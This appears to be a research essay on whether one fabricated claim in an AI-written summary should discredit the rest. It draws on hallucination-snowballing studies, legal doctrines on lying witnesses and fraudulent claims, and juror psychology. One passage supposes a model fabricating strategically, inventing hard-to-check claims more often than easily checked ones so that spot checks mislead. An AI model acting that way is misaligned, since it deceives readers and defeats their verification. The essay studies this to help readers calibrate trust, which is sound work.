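Human writing shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses news articles in which annotators labeled every event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. About 2.1% of the events labeled as certainly true or false were false, but when an article contained one false event, the rate for another was about 4%. However, labels of this type record whether an event happened according to the text. An article that correctly reports a canceled meeting contains a "false" event, so this is weak evidence about unreliable articles.

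Errors in the same output can also share only part of their cause. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by how consistent and how confident they are, gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception and also makes up obscure dates. The misconception probably came from the training data and the dates from a gap in it, so a reader who found the misconception would learn little about whether the dates were accurate. The classification has so far been tried only on short answers with one claim each.

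### Early errors and later ones

Errors may also cluster because one leads to another. Everything a language model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks with one correct, long answer, such as multiplying matrices. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. That could be because some problems are harder than others, so the researchers also ran an experiment. In one task, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. Each letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake gives no reason for a later one. The researchers altered the model's partial answer, corrupting correct letters or fixing wrong ones, and had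 it generate the next letter again.

Corrupting the answer so far made the next letter less likely to be right. Accuracy across the whole answer had about twice the effect of accuracy in the last ten letters, and corrupting letters did more harm than fixing them did good. Length had a separate effect, but nearly all of it appeared within the first 67 letters. The experiment shows that errors can cause more errors even where they have no logical connection, but not how strong the effect is in ordinary prose.

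In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The starting figure is high because they had selected answers that built on a wrong fact.

Surprisingly, substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well as substituting the right one. If false facts in general led to more false claims, the right fact should have worked better. The later errors may have elaborated on the particular mistake, so that any substitution would interrupt them. Or some may have been separate inventions that happened not to recur when the model tried again. Readers therefore have more reason to suspect the claims that elaborate on a fabrication than the rest.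 If the trial doesn't exist, its sample size, follow-up study and reported drop in absences are invented too.

Larger models may not be safer in this respect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations snowball faster in larger models, and attributes part of the decline to models conditioning on their own output.

The effect also appears in research agents, which search, read and write over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced later errors to earlier hallucinations that seemed to support them. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the first third of the process. The links are inferred from the content of the claims, so they show possible dependence, not proven causes. Still, an invented source early in an agent's work is a reason to check everything that relies on it.

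### How far distrust should spread

A conclusion that rests only on the fabrication loses its support, whatever the fabrication implies about the system. The official should go back to what they believed about that conclusion before reading the fabricated claim.

How far the distrust extends depends on what the "process" in the worked example refers to. If the 10% means that the system is usually careful but writes one bad summary in ten, the distrust applies only to this summary. If it means a 10% chance that the system is bad in general, the distrust applies to everything it writes.

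If a model has a long test record, one more fabrication tells the official almost nothing new about the model in general. For example, if evaluators have found fabrications in 50 of 1,000 summaries, another summary with a fabrication raises the rate from 5.0% to about 5.1%. But if fabrications tend to cluster within summaries, the official may still have learned a lot about this one.

A conversation falls between the two, because its earlier turns become input for later ones. *MedBench v5* (2026) tested three medical models on cases in which information was missing, late or contradictory. These difficulties had little effect on how often the models first made unsupported claims, but more often led them to keep such claims from one turn to the next and reuse them in the diagnosis. False citations seem to be especially harmful. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies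 via Internal State Analysis* (2026) found that models were more likely to invent supporting material for a false claim when the claim came with a fabricated citation. After finding an invented trial, the official would do better to start a new conversation than to ask for a corrected summary in the old one.

When several AI agents work together, a reader may have to judge the reliability of the whole group rather than of each agent. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents exchanged answers over five rounds. Checking claims externally, giving less weight to unreliable agents and isolating some of them reduced the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. Agreement among agents that have read each other's answers is therefore poor evidence that a claim is true.

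### Internal signs of invention

The official sees only the text, but researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Sadi and colleagues reviewed earlier work that found these activations often contain information about correctness that doesn't appear in the answer. In their own evaluation of five models, 77% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

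One possible reason is that false statements tend to appear together in training text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* argues that a model can therefore predict text better if it tracks whether the current passage is true.

An internal signal of this kind doesn't prove deception, because many probes detect uncertainty, meaning that the model would give different answers if asked again. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, so it had no stable answer to conceal. They also show that ordinary training would produce errors even from error-free data, which fits habitual fabrication.

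The experiment on factual answers supports the same conclusion. When Sadi and colleagues asked each question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases, so the fabrications had mostly filled gaps where the models could not supply the correct fact. But the questions were deliberately obscure. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier used facts that models did have, and found that models supported a wrong answer with further claims that they rejected when asked about them separately. Even that could reflect a tendency to stay consistent with what they had already written.

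The signals are also too weak to show a reader which claims to doubt. Amit and colleagues compared correct and incorrect items from the same answer, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. For many models, the correct item had the higher confidence only 45–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models trained to reason were more accurate, but their confidence scores were less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

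Strategic fabrication is still possible, and it would undermine the worked example because the claims the official can easily check would no longer be representative. Suppose the fabricating process invents 5% of easily checked claims and 35% of the others, while the careful process still gets 1% of both wrong. Before any checks, the expected error rate of the hard-to-check claims is 4.4%. If the official checks five easy claims and all are true, that rate falls only to 3.8%. If one of the five is false, it rises to about 12%. The official would learn more from a few checks on obscure claims, such as a quotation from an unpublished interview, than from many checks on famous studies.

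## Legal rules on partial falsehood: disbelieving the witness and forfeiting the claim

Courts often hear from people who mix one lie with many truths, and they use two kinds of rule in these cases. Rules of belief address the school official's problem of how much of the remaining testimony to accept. Rules of forfeiture address the developer's problem. They are meant to discourage others from lying, so they take a benefit, such as an insurance payment, away from a person who lied to get it, even when the court knows exactly which part of the story was false.

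### From a duty to disbelieve to an option

The Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything." English judges were applying it in treason trials by the late seventeenth century, and it may be older. It began as a mandatory presumption, so once a witness had testified falsely on one matter, the jury had to treat that witness as unreliable on every other. Veto scoring treats an AI output in much the same way.

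By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could draw this conclusion but did not have to. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, reasoned in 1809 that a person who has sworn falsely about one fact may still "feel the obligation of an oath" later. American law was slower to change. In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), the US Supreme Court still described courts as bound to apply the maxim to a witness who swore falsely on a point he could not have been mistaken about.

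Many courts now treat the maxim as an optional inference, and some have dropped it as a formal rule. Under California's standard instruction, which Judge Lance Ito gave at O.J. Simpson's murder trial, jurors are to distrust a witness who was willfully false in one material part of the testimony. They may reject the rest unless they think it is probably true, but they could do so even without the instruction.

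### What "willful" and "material" filter out

The usual version of the rule requires the falsehood to be willful, meaning that the witness knew it was false, and material to the case.

The first condition excludes honest mistakes. A witness who gets a date wrong may be right about everything else, and jurors already knew that memory is fallible. Lying is different because it shows a willingness to deceive the court, which could affect any part of the testimony. The invented trial and the wrong survey date differ in the same way.

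The materiality condition excludes lies about side matters. People lie in court about their age, their debts or an affair for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Such a lie is weak evidence of whether the witness saw a car run a red light. The condition also stops lawyers from spending a trial looking for small lies.

Materiality is the weaker of the two conditions. An immaterial lie can be more worrying than a material one, because someone who lies about trivial matters for no visible reason may be a habitual liar, while a witness with a lot to gain from one particular lie may be truthful about everything else. Requiring materiality makes more sense as a way to limit what courts spend time on than as a test of honesty.

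### Wigmore's and Posner's objections

The maxim's best-known critic was John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence was a standard work in American courts. Wigmore thought the maxim was trivial if it meant only that a liar may be lying elsewhere, since jurors don't need a judge to tell them that, and false if it meant that a liar is always lying elsewhere. He also thought it did harm in practice, because jurors misunderstood its force and lawyers used it to demand new trials over unimportant points.

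Posner (2007) took up these criticisms in an asylum case, *Kadia v. Mukasey* (which other courts cite as *Kadia v. Gonzales*). Henry Kadia said that the authorities in Cameroon had repeatedly arrested and tortured him for supporting the secession of the country's English-speaking region. The immigration judge found inconsistencies in his account and concluded that it was either exaggerated or completely untrue, and that it didn't matter which.

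Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, replied that the difference was vital. If the police had arrested Kadia three times instead of six, and had beaten him without also pouring burning rubber on his back, he could still have good reason to fear going home. Posner wrote that the immigration judge had in effect applied a "discredited doctrine" by failing to separate material lies from innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations. Witnesses, he noted, are "prone to fudge, to fumble, to misspeak", and if every slip made a witness unbelievable, few trials would reach a judgment.

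Some of the supposed falsehoods were the immigration judge's mistakes. A supporting affidavit and Kadia's written statement both used "die heart" for "diehard", so the judge suspected that Kadia had forged the affidavit. But "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroonian English. The judge also noted that Kadia had not mentioned the burning rubber when describing one detention, but he was asked about something else before he could. The judge, as the verifier, had wrongly rejected true claims and then applied the maxim to discredit the whole testimony because of them.

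The court ordered a new hearing without finding that Kadia was telling the truth, and it noted that other inconsistencies might justify disbelieving him. Posner accepted that some slips show that a witness is a liar "whether or not they go to the core" of the testimony. He objected mainly to treating mistakes as lies, which leaves open what a court should infer from a proven lie.

### Courts that still use the maxim

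The same year, another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, defended the maxim in *Siewe v. Gonzales*, which also involved an asylum seeker from Cameroon. The court reasoned that asylum applicants often have little evidence beyond their own word, so one forged document or false statement can "infect" everything else that depends on it. It said the maxim is as natural a tool for fact-finders as a hammer is for a carpenter.

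The decision also listed situations in which the tool is the wrong one:

- Independent sources corroborate the evidence, in which case the judge must still assess it.
- The applicant used forged papers to escape persecution, which may even support the claim.
- The falsehood is wholly ancillary to the claim. It may then be too little, on its own, to discredit the rest.
- The applicant made the false statement in an airport interview, where the circumstances may excuse it.
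- The applicant submitted a fake document without knowing, or having reason to know, that it was fake.

*Sai Hua Liu v. Gonzales*, a later case in the same court, quotes the rule in *Siewe* that a finding of fraud affects all evidence whose force relies "in any part" on the applicant's credibility. The Second Circuit's *Kurtaj v. Gonzales*, also later, cites both this rule and an earlier ruling that disbelief on one part of a claim need not undermine parts with an independent factual basis. In 2010, the Second Circuit considered an applicant named Bah, who had withdrawn a false story and offered a new one. It held that the immigration judge did not have to accept the new story, even though courts should encourage people to withdraw false testimony. A chatbot that apologizes for inventing a study and supplies another is in a similar position.

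The hardest cases involve two separate stories from one person. Bea and Christen (2013), in *Li v. Holder*, disagreed about a Chinese asylum seeker, Enying Li, who gave two reasons for fearing return. She said officials had forced her to have an abortion, and police had arrested and beaten her for attending a church in private homes. Her account of the church had two contradictions. She linked her passport application to trouble with the police over the church, but she had received the passport about a year before the arrest. She also said she was unbaptized because members first had to attend for six to twelve months, but that she had attended for 19 months.

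Neither contradiction had anything to do with the abortion, but the immigration authorities rejected both claims, and a majority of the appeals court agreed. Bea, writing for the majority, reasoned that Li's credibility was central to both claims because her own testimony was the only evidence she had offered for either. The majority would not have applied the maxim to a claim based on a provable fact, such as having two children. It also replied to Posner that its version of the maxim covers only willful and material falsehoods. But the opinion describes contradictions without citing a separate finding that Li had lied on purpose.

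Bea also argued that if each claim were judged separately, applicants would file as many as possible and hope that one escaped contradiction. That incentive may be a good reason for a forfeiture rule, but it is not evidence about whether the abortion took place.

Christen, dissenting, objected that no court would now decide whether officials had forced Li to have an abortion. Immigration cases took an average of 580 days in 2013, before any appeal, and people who flee often can't bring documents, so honest applicants contradict themselves too.

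Both sides accept that a lie does not weaken independently supported evidence. They disagree about how much a flaw in one story should count against another when the only evidence is the witness's word. In probability terms, that depends on why the first story was wrong. Confusion about dates is weak evidence against the abortion claim. Inventing the church membership would be stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because a person with one true claim may add a false one to be safe.

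### Why insurers can refuse the whole claim

Under English common law, a policyholder who dishonestly exaggerates an insurance claim loses all of it, including the honest part, even when the true loss is known. If a fire destroys £10,000 of furniture and the owner knowingly claims £20,000, the insurer owes nothing.

The leading case, *Britton v Royal Insurance Co* (1866), concerned a fire policy. Sumption (2016), in *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG*, traces the forfeiture rule from that case and says its purpose is deterrence. If a policyholder could still recover a genuine £10,000 loss after claiming £20,000, they would risk nothing by inflating the claim. Judges have justified the rule's harshness on the ground that insurers depend on policyholders to tell them what they lost. Scottish judges at first rejected the rule, and in 1899 they allowed a claimant to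 recover the genuine part of an inflated claim.

The shipowners in *Versloot* argued that there was little evidence that the rule deters fraud. Sumption said the point had some force but doubted it was relevant, because courts can rarely measure how legal rules change behavior. Judges rely instead on shared moral values and their "instincts about the motivation of rational beings". The age of the rule is therefore not evidence that vetoes deter lying.

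### A lie that turned out not to matter

*Versloot* concerned a ship's manager who invented a source. In January 2010, seawater flooded the engine room of the cargo ship *DC Merwestone* and ruined the main engine. The insurers' solicitors asked for an explanation. The manager, Chris Kornet, had a theory that an alarm had sounded at about noon and that the crew had not investigated because of heavy weather. He thought this plausible, but he falsely claimed in an email that the crew had told him about it.

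The trial judge found that the policy covered the loss of about €3.2 million whether or not an alarm had sounded. He still held, with regret, that the owners had forfeited the entire claim, because earlier cases had extended the forfeiture rule from exaggerated claims to valid claims supported by a lie. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the UK Supreme Court reversed the decision by four votes to one, according to its official summary, *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016).

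Sumption, for the majority, separated exaggerated claims from "collateral lies", which prove irrelevant to the policyholder's right to payment once a court has found the facts. Someone who exaggerates is trying to get money that the insurer doesn't owe, while someone who tells a collateral lie is trying to get money that the insurer has owed since the loss, so the claim itself is honest. The insurer may waste time investigating the lie, but losing €3.2 million would be a disproportionate penalty for that.

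The other judges in the majority pointed to further penalties that a liar faces. *Versloot Dredging and the sudden death of fraudulent devices* (Sinclair, Savage and Folkard, 2016) lists among them prosecution, extra legal costs, cancellation of the policy and loss of credibility at trial, which Lord Toulson called a "boomerang effect". The majority could be lenient about forfeiture partly because a liar would still lose credibility under the rule of belief.

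Lord Mance, who had set out the wider rule in a 2002 case, dissented. In his view, a court should judge a lie by what people knew when the claimant told it. If the lie would have significantly improved the claimant's prospects at that point, the claim should fail, even if a trial later shows the lie was unnecessary. Otherwise, he said, people with a "bad, exaggerated or questionable claim can tell lies with virtual impunity" (quoted in Soyer, 2016, *Case Comment*).

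The facts of the case partly support this argument. When Kornet wrote the email, nobody had established the cause of the flood, and he had received advice that the policy might not pay if the owners bore any responsibility. He lied to draw attention away from that possibility. It was clear only in hindsight that the lie had gained the owners nothing. Most insurance claims also end without a trial, as Sinclair and colleagues point out, so the parties may never learn whether a lie was collateral.

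Courts elsewhere have split on the same question. Sumption describes an Australian burglary victim who damaged a door further before photographing it for the insurer but kept the claim because the break-in was real. In a later Australian case, a woman lost her entire claim because she blamed thieves for a crash that had happened while her son was driving, not realizing that the policy covered him. American courts, interpreting fraud clauses in fire policies, have generally asked whether the lie could have influenced the insurer at the time, which is close to Lord Mance's test.

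Insurers can also restore the harsher rule by contract. Soyer cites a standard set of shipping terms from 2003 under which the insurer does not pay if the policyholder knowingly or recklessly relied on false evidence. A grader can similarly announce in advance that any invented source will reduce the score to zero, even if the source doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Exaggerated injuries

English courts long treated people who lied when suing for an injury more leniently than people who lied when claiming on their own insurance. UK Human Rights Blog's *What lies do to claims* (2016) gives the example of a Mr Hayward, who claimed more than £400,000 from his employer for a back injury and settled for just under £135,000. After neighbors reported that he was lying, a court set the settlement aside and valued the genuine injury at £14,700, which he could keep, less legal costs. If he had made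 the same claim on his own health insurance, he would have lost the entire claim.

In *Fairclough Homes Limited v Summers*, Clarke (2012) explains why the Supreme Court kept the gentler approach. Summers fell from a stacker truck at work and broke bones in his hand and heel. He claimed £838,616, saying that he was in constant pain, needed crutches outdoors and could not work. Secret filming showed him working. It also showed him using crutches to enter and leave his doctors' premises, but not on the journeys there and back. The trial judge found that he had been fit for work since mid-2007 and valued the true claim at £88,716.76, about 11% of the original figure.

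The employer's insurers asked the Supreme Court to throw out the whole case. The justices held that courts have this power after a trial but should use it only in very exceptional circumstances, perhaps when a claimant has attempted a massive deception but has only a very small genuine claim. Clarke did not accept that dishonest claimants would otherwise go undeterred, because they can face large legal costs, reduced interest and prison for contempt of court.

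Summers's lies also damaged his credibility as a witness. The trial judge accepted his evidence only where something else supported it, and refused to draw any inference in his favor. The justices thought an honest claim would probably have brought him more. After deductions of about £63,000 for state benefits and £10,000 for an advance, he was likely to receive little, if anything.

The Law Commission's *Fraud by victims of personal injury* records that academics and practitioners criticised the decision for doing too little to deter fraud. In a speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2013), Lord Clarke himself acknowledged that some people thought the court had been "too feeble minded".

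Parliament then reversed the default for personal injury cases in England and Wales. Under section 57 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, if a claimant is entitled to damages but has been "fundamentally dishonest" about the claim, the court must dismiss all of it, including the honest parts, unless that would cause the claimant "substantial injustice". The same applies to a claimant who dishonestly supports another person's claim from the same accident. Before the Act, a couple with real whiplash injuries had kept their damages after backing a false claim that the husband's mother was in the car.

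The Act doesn't define fundamental dishonesty. In a 2018 case, a volunteer at the London Olympics had broken his arm in a fall and supported part of his claim with false invoices from a gardener. The High Court asked whether the dishonesty had substantially affected how he presented his case, in a way that could have significantly harmed the defendant. It had, so he lost the whole claim. The court also held that losing the honest part of the damages is not in itself a substantial injustice, since otherwise the exception for substantial injustice would leave the rule with no effect.

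Section 57 still gives a dishonest claimant credit for the honest part of the claim, but only against any costs the claimant has to pay the defendant. The court must record what the honest part was worth and subtract that sum from those costs. If the honest part was worth £10,000 and the defendant's costs were £25,000, the claimant pays £15,000.

### One deception and a whole patent

US patent law has the closest legal parallel to a veto over a list of claims, though that veto backfired. A patent contains numbered claims, each describing something the owner can stop others from making or selling. Courts normally judge validity claim by claim, so one invalid claim doesn't invalidate the others. The exception is "inequitable conduct". If an applicant deceived the patent office about even one claim, a court can refuse to enforce the entire patent, and sometimes related patents. As with insurance,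 the reason is unequal information, since an examiner hears only from the applicant and relies on the applicant's candor.

For years, courts used a sliding scale, on which strong evidence that the information was important could make up for weak evidence of intent to deceive. Companies accused of infringing a patent raised the defense routinely. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the majority of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, cited an estimate that the defense appeared in 80% of infringement cases. The rule was meant to make applicants more candid, but they protected themselves by sending examiners too many earlier publications to consider properly, often without explaining which ones mattered, and this made important information harder to find.

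The *Therasense* patent covered blood sugar test strips that worked without a protective membrane. An earlier patent from the same company described such a membrane as optional but preferred. The applicants told the US patent office that experts would read this to mean the membrane was required. They did not disclose that the company had told the European patent office something quite different about the same words.

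The court used the case to narrow the doctrine. An accused infringer must now prove a specific intent to deceive, and intent must be the single most reasonable inference from the evidence, so carelessness is not enough. The infringer must also show that the patent office would not have allowed the claim if it had known the truth. The one exception to this second requirement is flagrant misconduct, such as filing an affidavit that the applicant knows to be false, which counts as material whatever its effect.

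Four dissenting judges argued that these tests came close to abolishing the doctrine and would leave applicants with too little reason to be candid. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge again found inequitable conduct, even under the new standard.

### What carries over to AI outputs

If the AI system were a person who had invented the 14-school trial on purpose, the forfeiture rules would treat the school summary roughly as follows.

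| Rule | Trial supports a side point | Main conclusion rests on the trial but proves true anyway | Main conclusion rests on the trial and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summers* | Lose the trial | Lose the trial | Lose the trial and the conclusion |
| *Versloot*, majority | Summary stands | Summary stands | Lose everything |
| *Versloot*, Lord Mance | Summary probably stands | Lose everything | Lose everything |
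| Section 57 | Summary probably stands | Probably lose everything | Lose everything, barring substantial injustice |
| *Therasense*, if an invented study counts as flagrant misconduct | Lose everything | Lose everything | Lose everything |

The middle case matters most for AI, because a model will often invent a study to support a true claim. The *Versloot* majority's answer works only once a court has found the facts. An official reading the summary is more like an insurer who has just received a claim and can't yet tell whether the lie is collateral. The official could immediately apply Lord Mance's test, which is how much more persuasive the false detail made the summary at the time.

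Intent is harder to apply to AI. Almost every rule in this section depends on it, and courts infer it from motives, earlier statements and behavior such as Summers's use of crutches. With a model, evaluators have only indirect tests, such as rewording questions or warning it that its answers will be checked. Under the *Therasense* standard, most AI fabrications would probably not count as deceptive, because habitual gap-filling is usually at least as reasonable an explanation as an intent to deceive.

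Fabrication by a model is closer to recklessness, although recklessness is still a human state of mind. In English law, a false statement can be fraudulent if the speaker didn't care whether it was true, and the trial judge in *Versloot* called Kornet's email a "reckless untruth", not a carefully planned deceit. A model that repeats a fake reference from a web page there was no reason to doubt is like the applicant in the last *Siewe* exception, who unknowingly submits a forged document.

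The argument from oaths does not apply to AI models. According to Bea, the maxim's logic is that a person who lies willfully on a material matter has shown that their "oath" is worth nothing. A model swears no oath and risks no prosecution, so an invented study can't show that it was willing to break a solemn promise. Any case for doubting its other claims needs evidence that they came from the same process as the invented study.

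The limit that *Siewe* and *Li* place on disbelief applies better to AI output, because it depends on the evidence and not on the speaker's character. The invented trial counts only against claims for which the official has no evidence besides the summary.

The case for leniency is also weaker for a model. The judges in *Summers* and *Versloot* could leave a liar's valid claim intact because courts could also punish the lie through costs orders, contempt proceedings and prosecution. None of these applies to a model, although courts can punish a lawyer who files its fabrications. A low score in training may be the only penalty that affects the model, which strengthens the case for making that penalty severe. A model also has no right to a fair score, as an injured worker has to compensation, so rejecting its whole output in training over one fabrication does it no injustice.

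When the official throws away a summary with 19 true claims, the official loses that information, whereas an insurer that refuses a fraudulent insurance claim keeps the money and the liar loses it.

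## How jurors and readers react to one false detail

Judges can tell jurors how much weight they may give a falsehood, but rarely learn how much it influenced them. Psychologists study this with mock jurors, who read or watch a shortened trial and then give a verdict. Researchers can change one detail of the testimony, leave the rest alone, and measure how far the error lowers belief in everything else the witness said.

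### Confident errors do the most damage

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues ran two experiments for *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial about a campus burglary. The key witness was either certain of his testimony or admitted that he wasn't. In half the versions, he made an error, putting the thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did.

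Students found the witness more credible if he was certain, unless he made the error, in which case certainty made him less credible. As Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, the unsure witness who made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as the certain witness who made none. But only about 12 students read each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

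In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Both were sure how it had happened, but one was also sure what they had been doing earlier that day, while the other was only moderately sure. Participants at first favored the more confident witness. After learning that both were wrong about their earlier activities, which had nothing to do with the accident, they no longer did. Jarrett writes that participants now found the less confident witness more credible, while Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, says they found the two about equally credible.

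Tenney and colleagues explain these results by calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. If a witness expresses doubt about the one detail that turns out to be wrong, listeners can still trust what the witness was sure about. If the witness was equally sure of everything, listeners can't tell which other details might be wrong. The researchers advise people to express appropriate confidence, because otherwise one error will cast doubt on everything else they said.

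In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested whether people simply prefer cautious witnesses. Some participants read about a cautious witness who was sure of a detail that was wrong and doubted one that was right. Calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, explained whom participants believed, while neither confidence nor accuracy alone did.

In the second 2008 experiment, a confident witness misidentified a passenger. Participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin, who had probably been in the car. Ratings of the witness's credibility and honesty returned to their earlier level because the witness had had good reason to be sure.

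Using calibration to judge speakers seems to be a skill that people develop. In four experiments, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers but children aged five and six did not, although the children did consider confidence and accuracy.

Sadi and colleagues found that chatbots seldom hedge their wrong answers. Most fabrications are therefore confident errors, the type that most damaged witnesses' credibility. If the school summary had marked the 14-school trial as unconfirmed, the official would have had less reason to doubt the other 19 claims.

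### How one error affects the rest of the testimony

*Effects of a proven error on evaluations of witness testimony* (Lavis and Brewer, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants saw testimony with one proven error and judged how reliable the rest was. The error lowered their belief in both the other details and the testimony as a whole, partly by making the witness seem dishonest or forgetful.

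There was also some evidence that an error hurt the credibility of a witness's other details more when it concerned something less important to the case. This may be because a trivial mistake draws attention to the witness rather than to the point in question, as an important mistake would. The legal rule, by contrast, lets jurors distrust a witness only over a material falsehood.

Contradictions have a similar effect. For *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) showed 100 students a 25-minute video of a bank teller testifying about a robbery, with 25 students watching each of four versions. In three versions, a lawyer got her to admit that she had earlier given different answers. Some contradictions were about the robber's appearance, such as whether he was clean-shaven, and others were about the surroundings,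 such as the model of his car.

| Subject of the contradictions | Share of details contradicted | Guilty verdicts | Credibility (0–6) | Honesty (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Robber's appearance | 9.5% | 12% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Surroundings | 9.3% | 20% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Both | 16% | 8% | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The teller lost as much credibility when she contradicted herself about the surroundings as when she contradicted herself about the robber, even though she had to identify only the robber. Her honesty rating barely changed until she had contradicted herself about both. Most viewers seem to have concluded that she had a poor memory and was not lying.

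The verdicts are weaker evidence than the ratings. Only contradictions about the robber had a statistically significant effect on verdicts, and the numbers were small. Of the 50 viewers who saw those contradictions, 5 voted to convict, compared with 13 of the 50 who did not see them. The case was also weak, since only 32% voted to convict even when the teller was consistent. In an earlier experiment by Lindsay and colleagues, a witness contradicted herself only about the culprit's hair color, and verdicts did not change significantly. A single flaw may lower belief in a witness without changing the decision.

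The type of inconsistency matters too. In *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making*, Berman and Cutler (1996) found that contradictions reduced convictions more than details a witness mentioned for the first time in court, though both reduced them.

### Does one mistake predict others?

People strongly believe that one false detail discredits the rest of an account. In a survey for *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), Brewer and colleagues asked potential jurors which witness behaviors suggest inaccurate testimony. The top answer was making statements that conflict with earlier ones.

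The researchers then tested that belief by showing people a film of a robbery and interviewing them twice, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in witnesses' overall accuracy. The researchers also divided the testimony into five subjects: the robber's appearance, the robber's actions, the bystanders' appearance, the bystanders' actions, and objects. Accuracy on one subject did not predict accuracy on the others.

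Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009), in the *Handbook of Psychology of Investigative Interviewing*, reviewed 19 experiments of this type. A contradiction was a good reason to doubt the statement involved. In one experiment, contradictory statements were right 49% of the time and consistent ones 95%. Contradictory statements can hardly do better than 50%, since at least one of the two versions must be wrong. But witnesses who frequently contradicted themselves were not much less accurate overall. The correlation between contradictions and overall inaccuracy generally ranged from 0 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

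The same experiment also tested "false in everything" more closely. The researchers counted both contradictions and newly remembered details as inconsistencies, then looked only at the statements each witness had repeated unchanged. Of those statements, 94% were accurate among the most inconsistent witnesses, who had 12 to 18 inconsistencies, compared with 96% among the most consistent, who had six or fewer.

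The type of question was a better guide to accuracy. When asked simply to describe the robber, witnesses got 97% of the details they gave right after a few minutes and 94% after two weeks. When asked about a specific detail, such as the color of the robber's jacket, they were right 70% and 54% of the time. Witnesses can leave out what they don't remember when they answer an open question, but they are more likely to guess when asked for a specific detail.

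According to Fisher and colleagues, a witness's errors are only weakly linked because people process the parts of an event somewhat separately in memory. A customer who stares at a robber's gun may remember it well but not notice the car outside. A witness may also pick up one false detail from a news report and remember everything else correctly. Because such errors are local, they are weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest of the testimony.

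The researchers acknowledge that these findings have limits. Most of the studies came from two laboratories, nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and all the witnesses were trying to tell the truth. Most were also very accurate, which left little variation in accuracy for their mistakes to predict. A group that included careless or drunk witnesses might have shown a stronger link.

### Why a lie may say more than a mistake

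A liar has a motive, and the same motive can affect many statements. A suspect who invents an evening at a restaurant also has to invent the meal, the company and the journey home. Lies therefore tend to cluster around whatever the liar wants people to believe.

Contradictions are an unreliable way to find such lies, because a consistent story may only show that the speaker prepared it. In experiments where some people ate at a restaurant and others only pretended to, liars could rehearse consistent answers to questions they expected. They contradicted each other more often than truthful people did when interviewers asked something unexpected, such as where the nearest diners had been sitting.

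Research on how people form impressions helps explain why readers react so differently to lies and mistakes. In the 1980s, the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found that people give more weight to bad behavior than to good when judging honesty, but more weight to success than to failure when judging ability. They proposed that people look for behavior that separates one type of person from another. Liars tell the truth most of the time, so one honest statement is weak evidence of honesty, while an honest person rarely commits fraud. Success is the better evidence of ability, because a strong chess player sometimes loses to a weak one, but a beginner almost never beats a grandmaster.

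Readers will therefore tend to doubt the whole summary if they see the invented trial as a lie, and much less if they see it as a gap in the system's knowledge. The stronger reaction can be reasonable even if the system had no intent to deceive, because careful work rarely contains an invented study.

Users react somewhat more strongly to hallucinations than to factual errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compares apologies from chatbots, also classified how users responded to different errors. About 17.5% of reactions to a hallucination expressed distrust, compared with 9.2% for a factual error. Users were also more likely to say they would change how they used the system after a hallucination (15.5% against 8.7%). Even so, most reactions to hallucinations didn't express distrust, and 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes.

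### How far trust in an AI system falls

People's stated trust may not match their behavior. In its review of earlier studies, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes skepticism (whether users doubt an answer), verification (whether they check it) and reliance (whether they act on it).

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reliance. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students answered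 the question again and then learned the correct answer.

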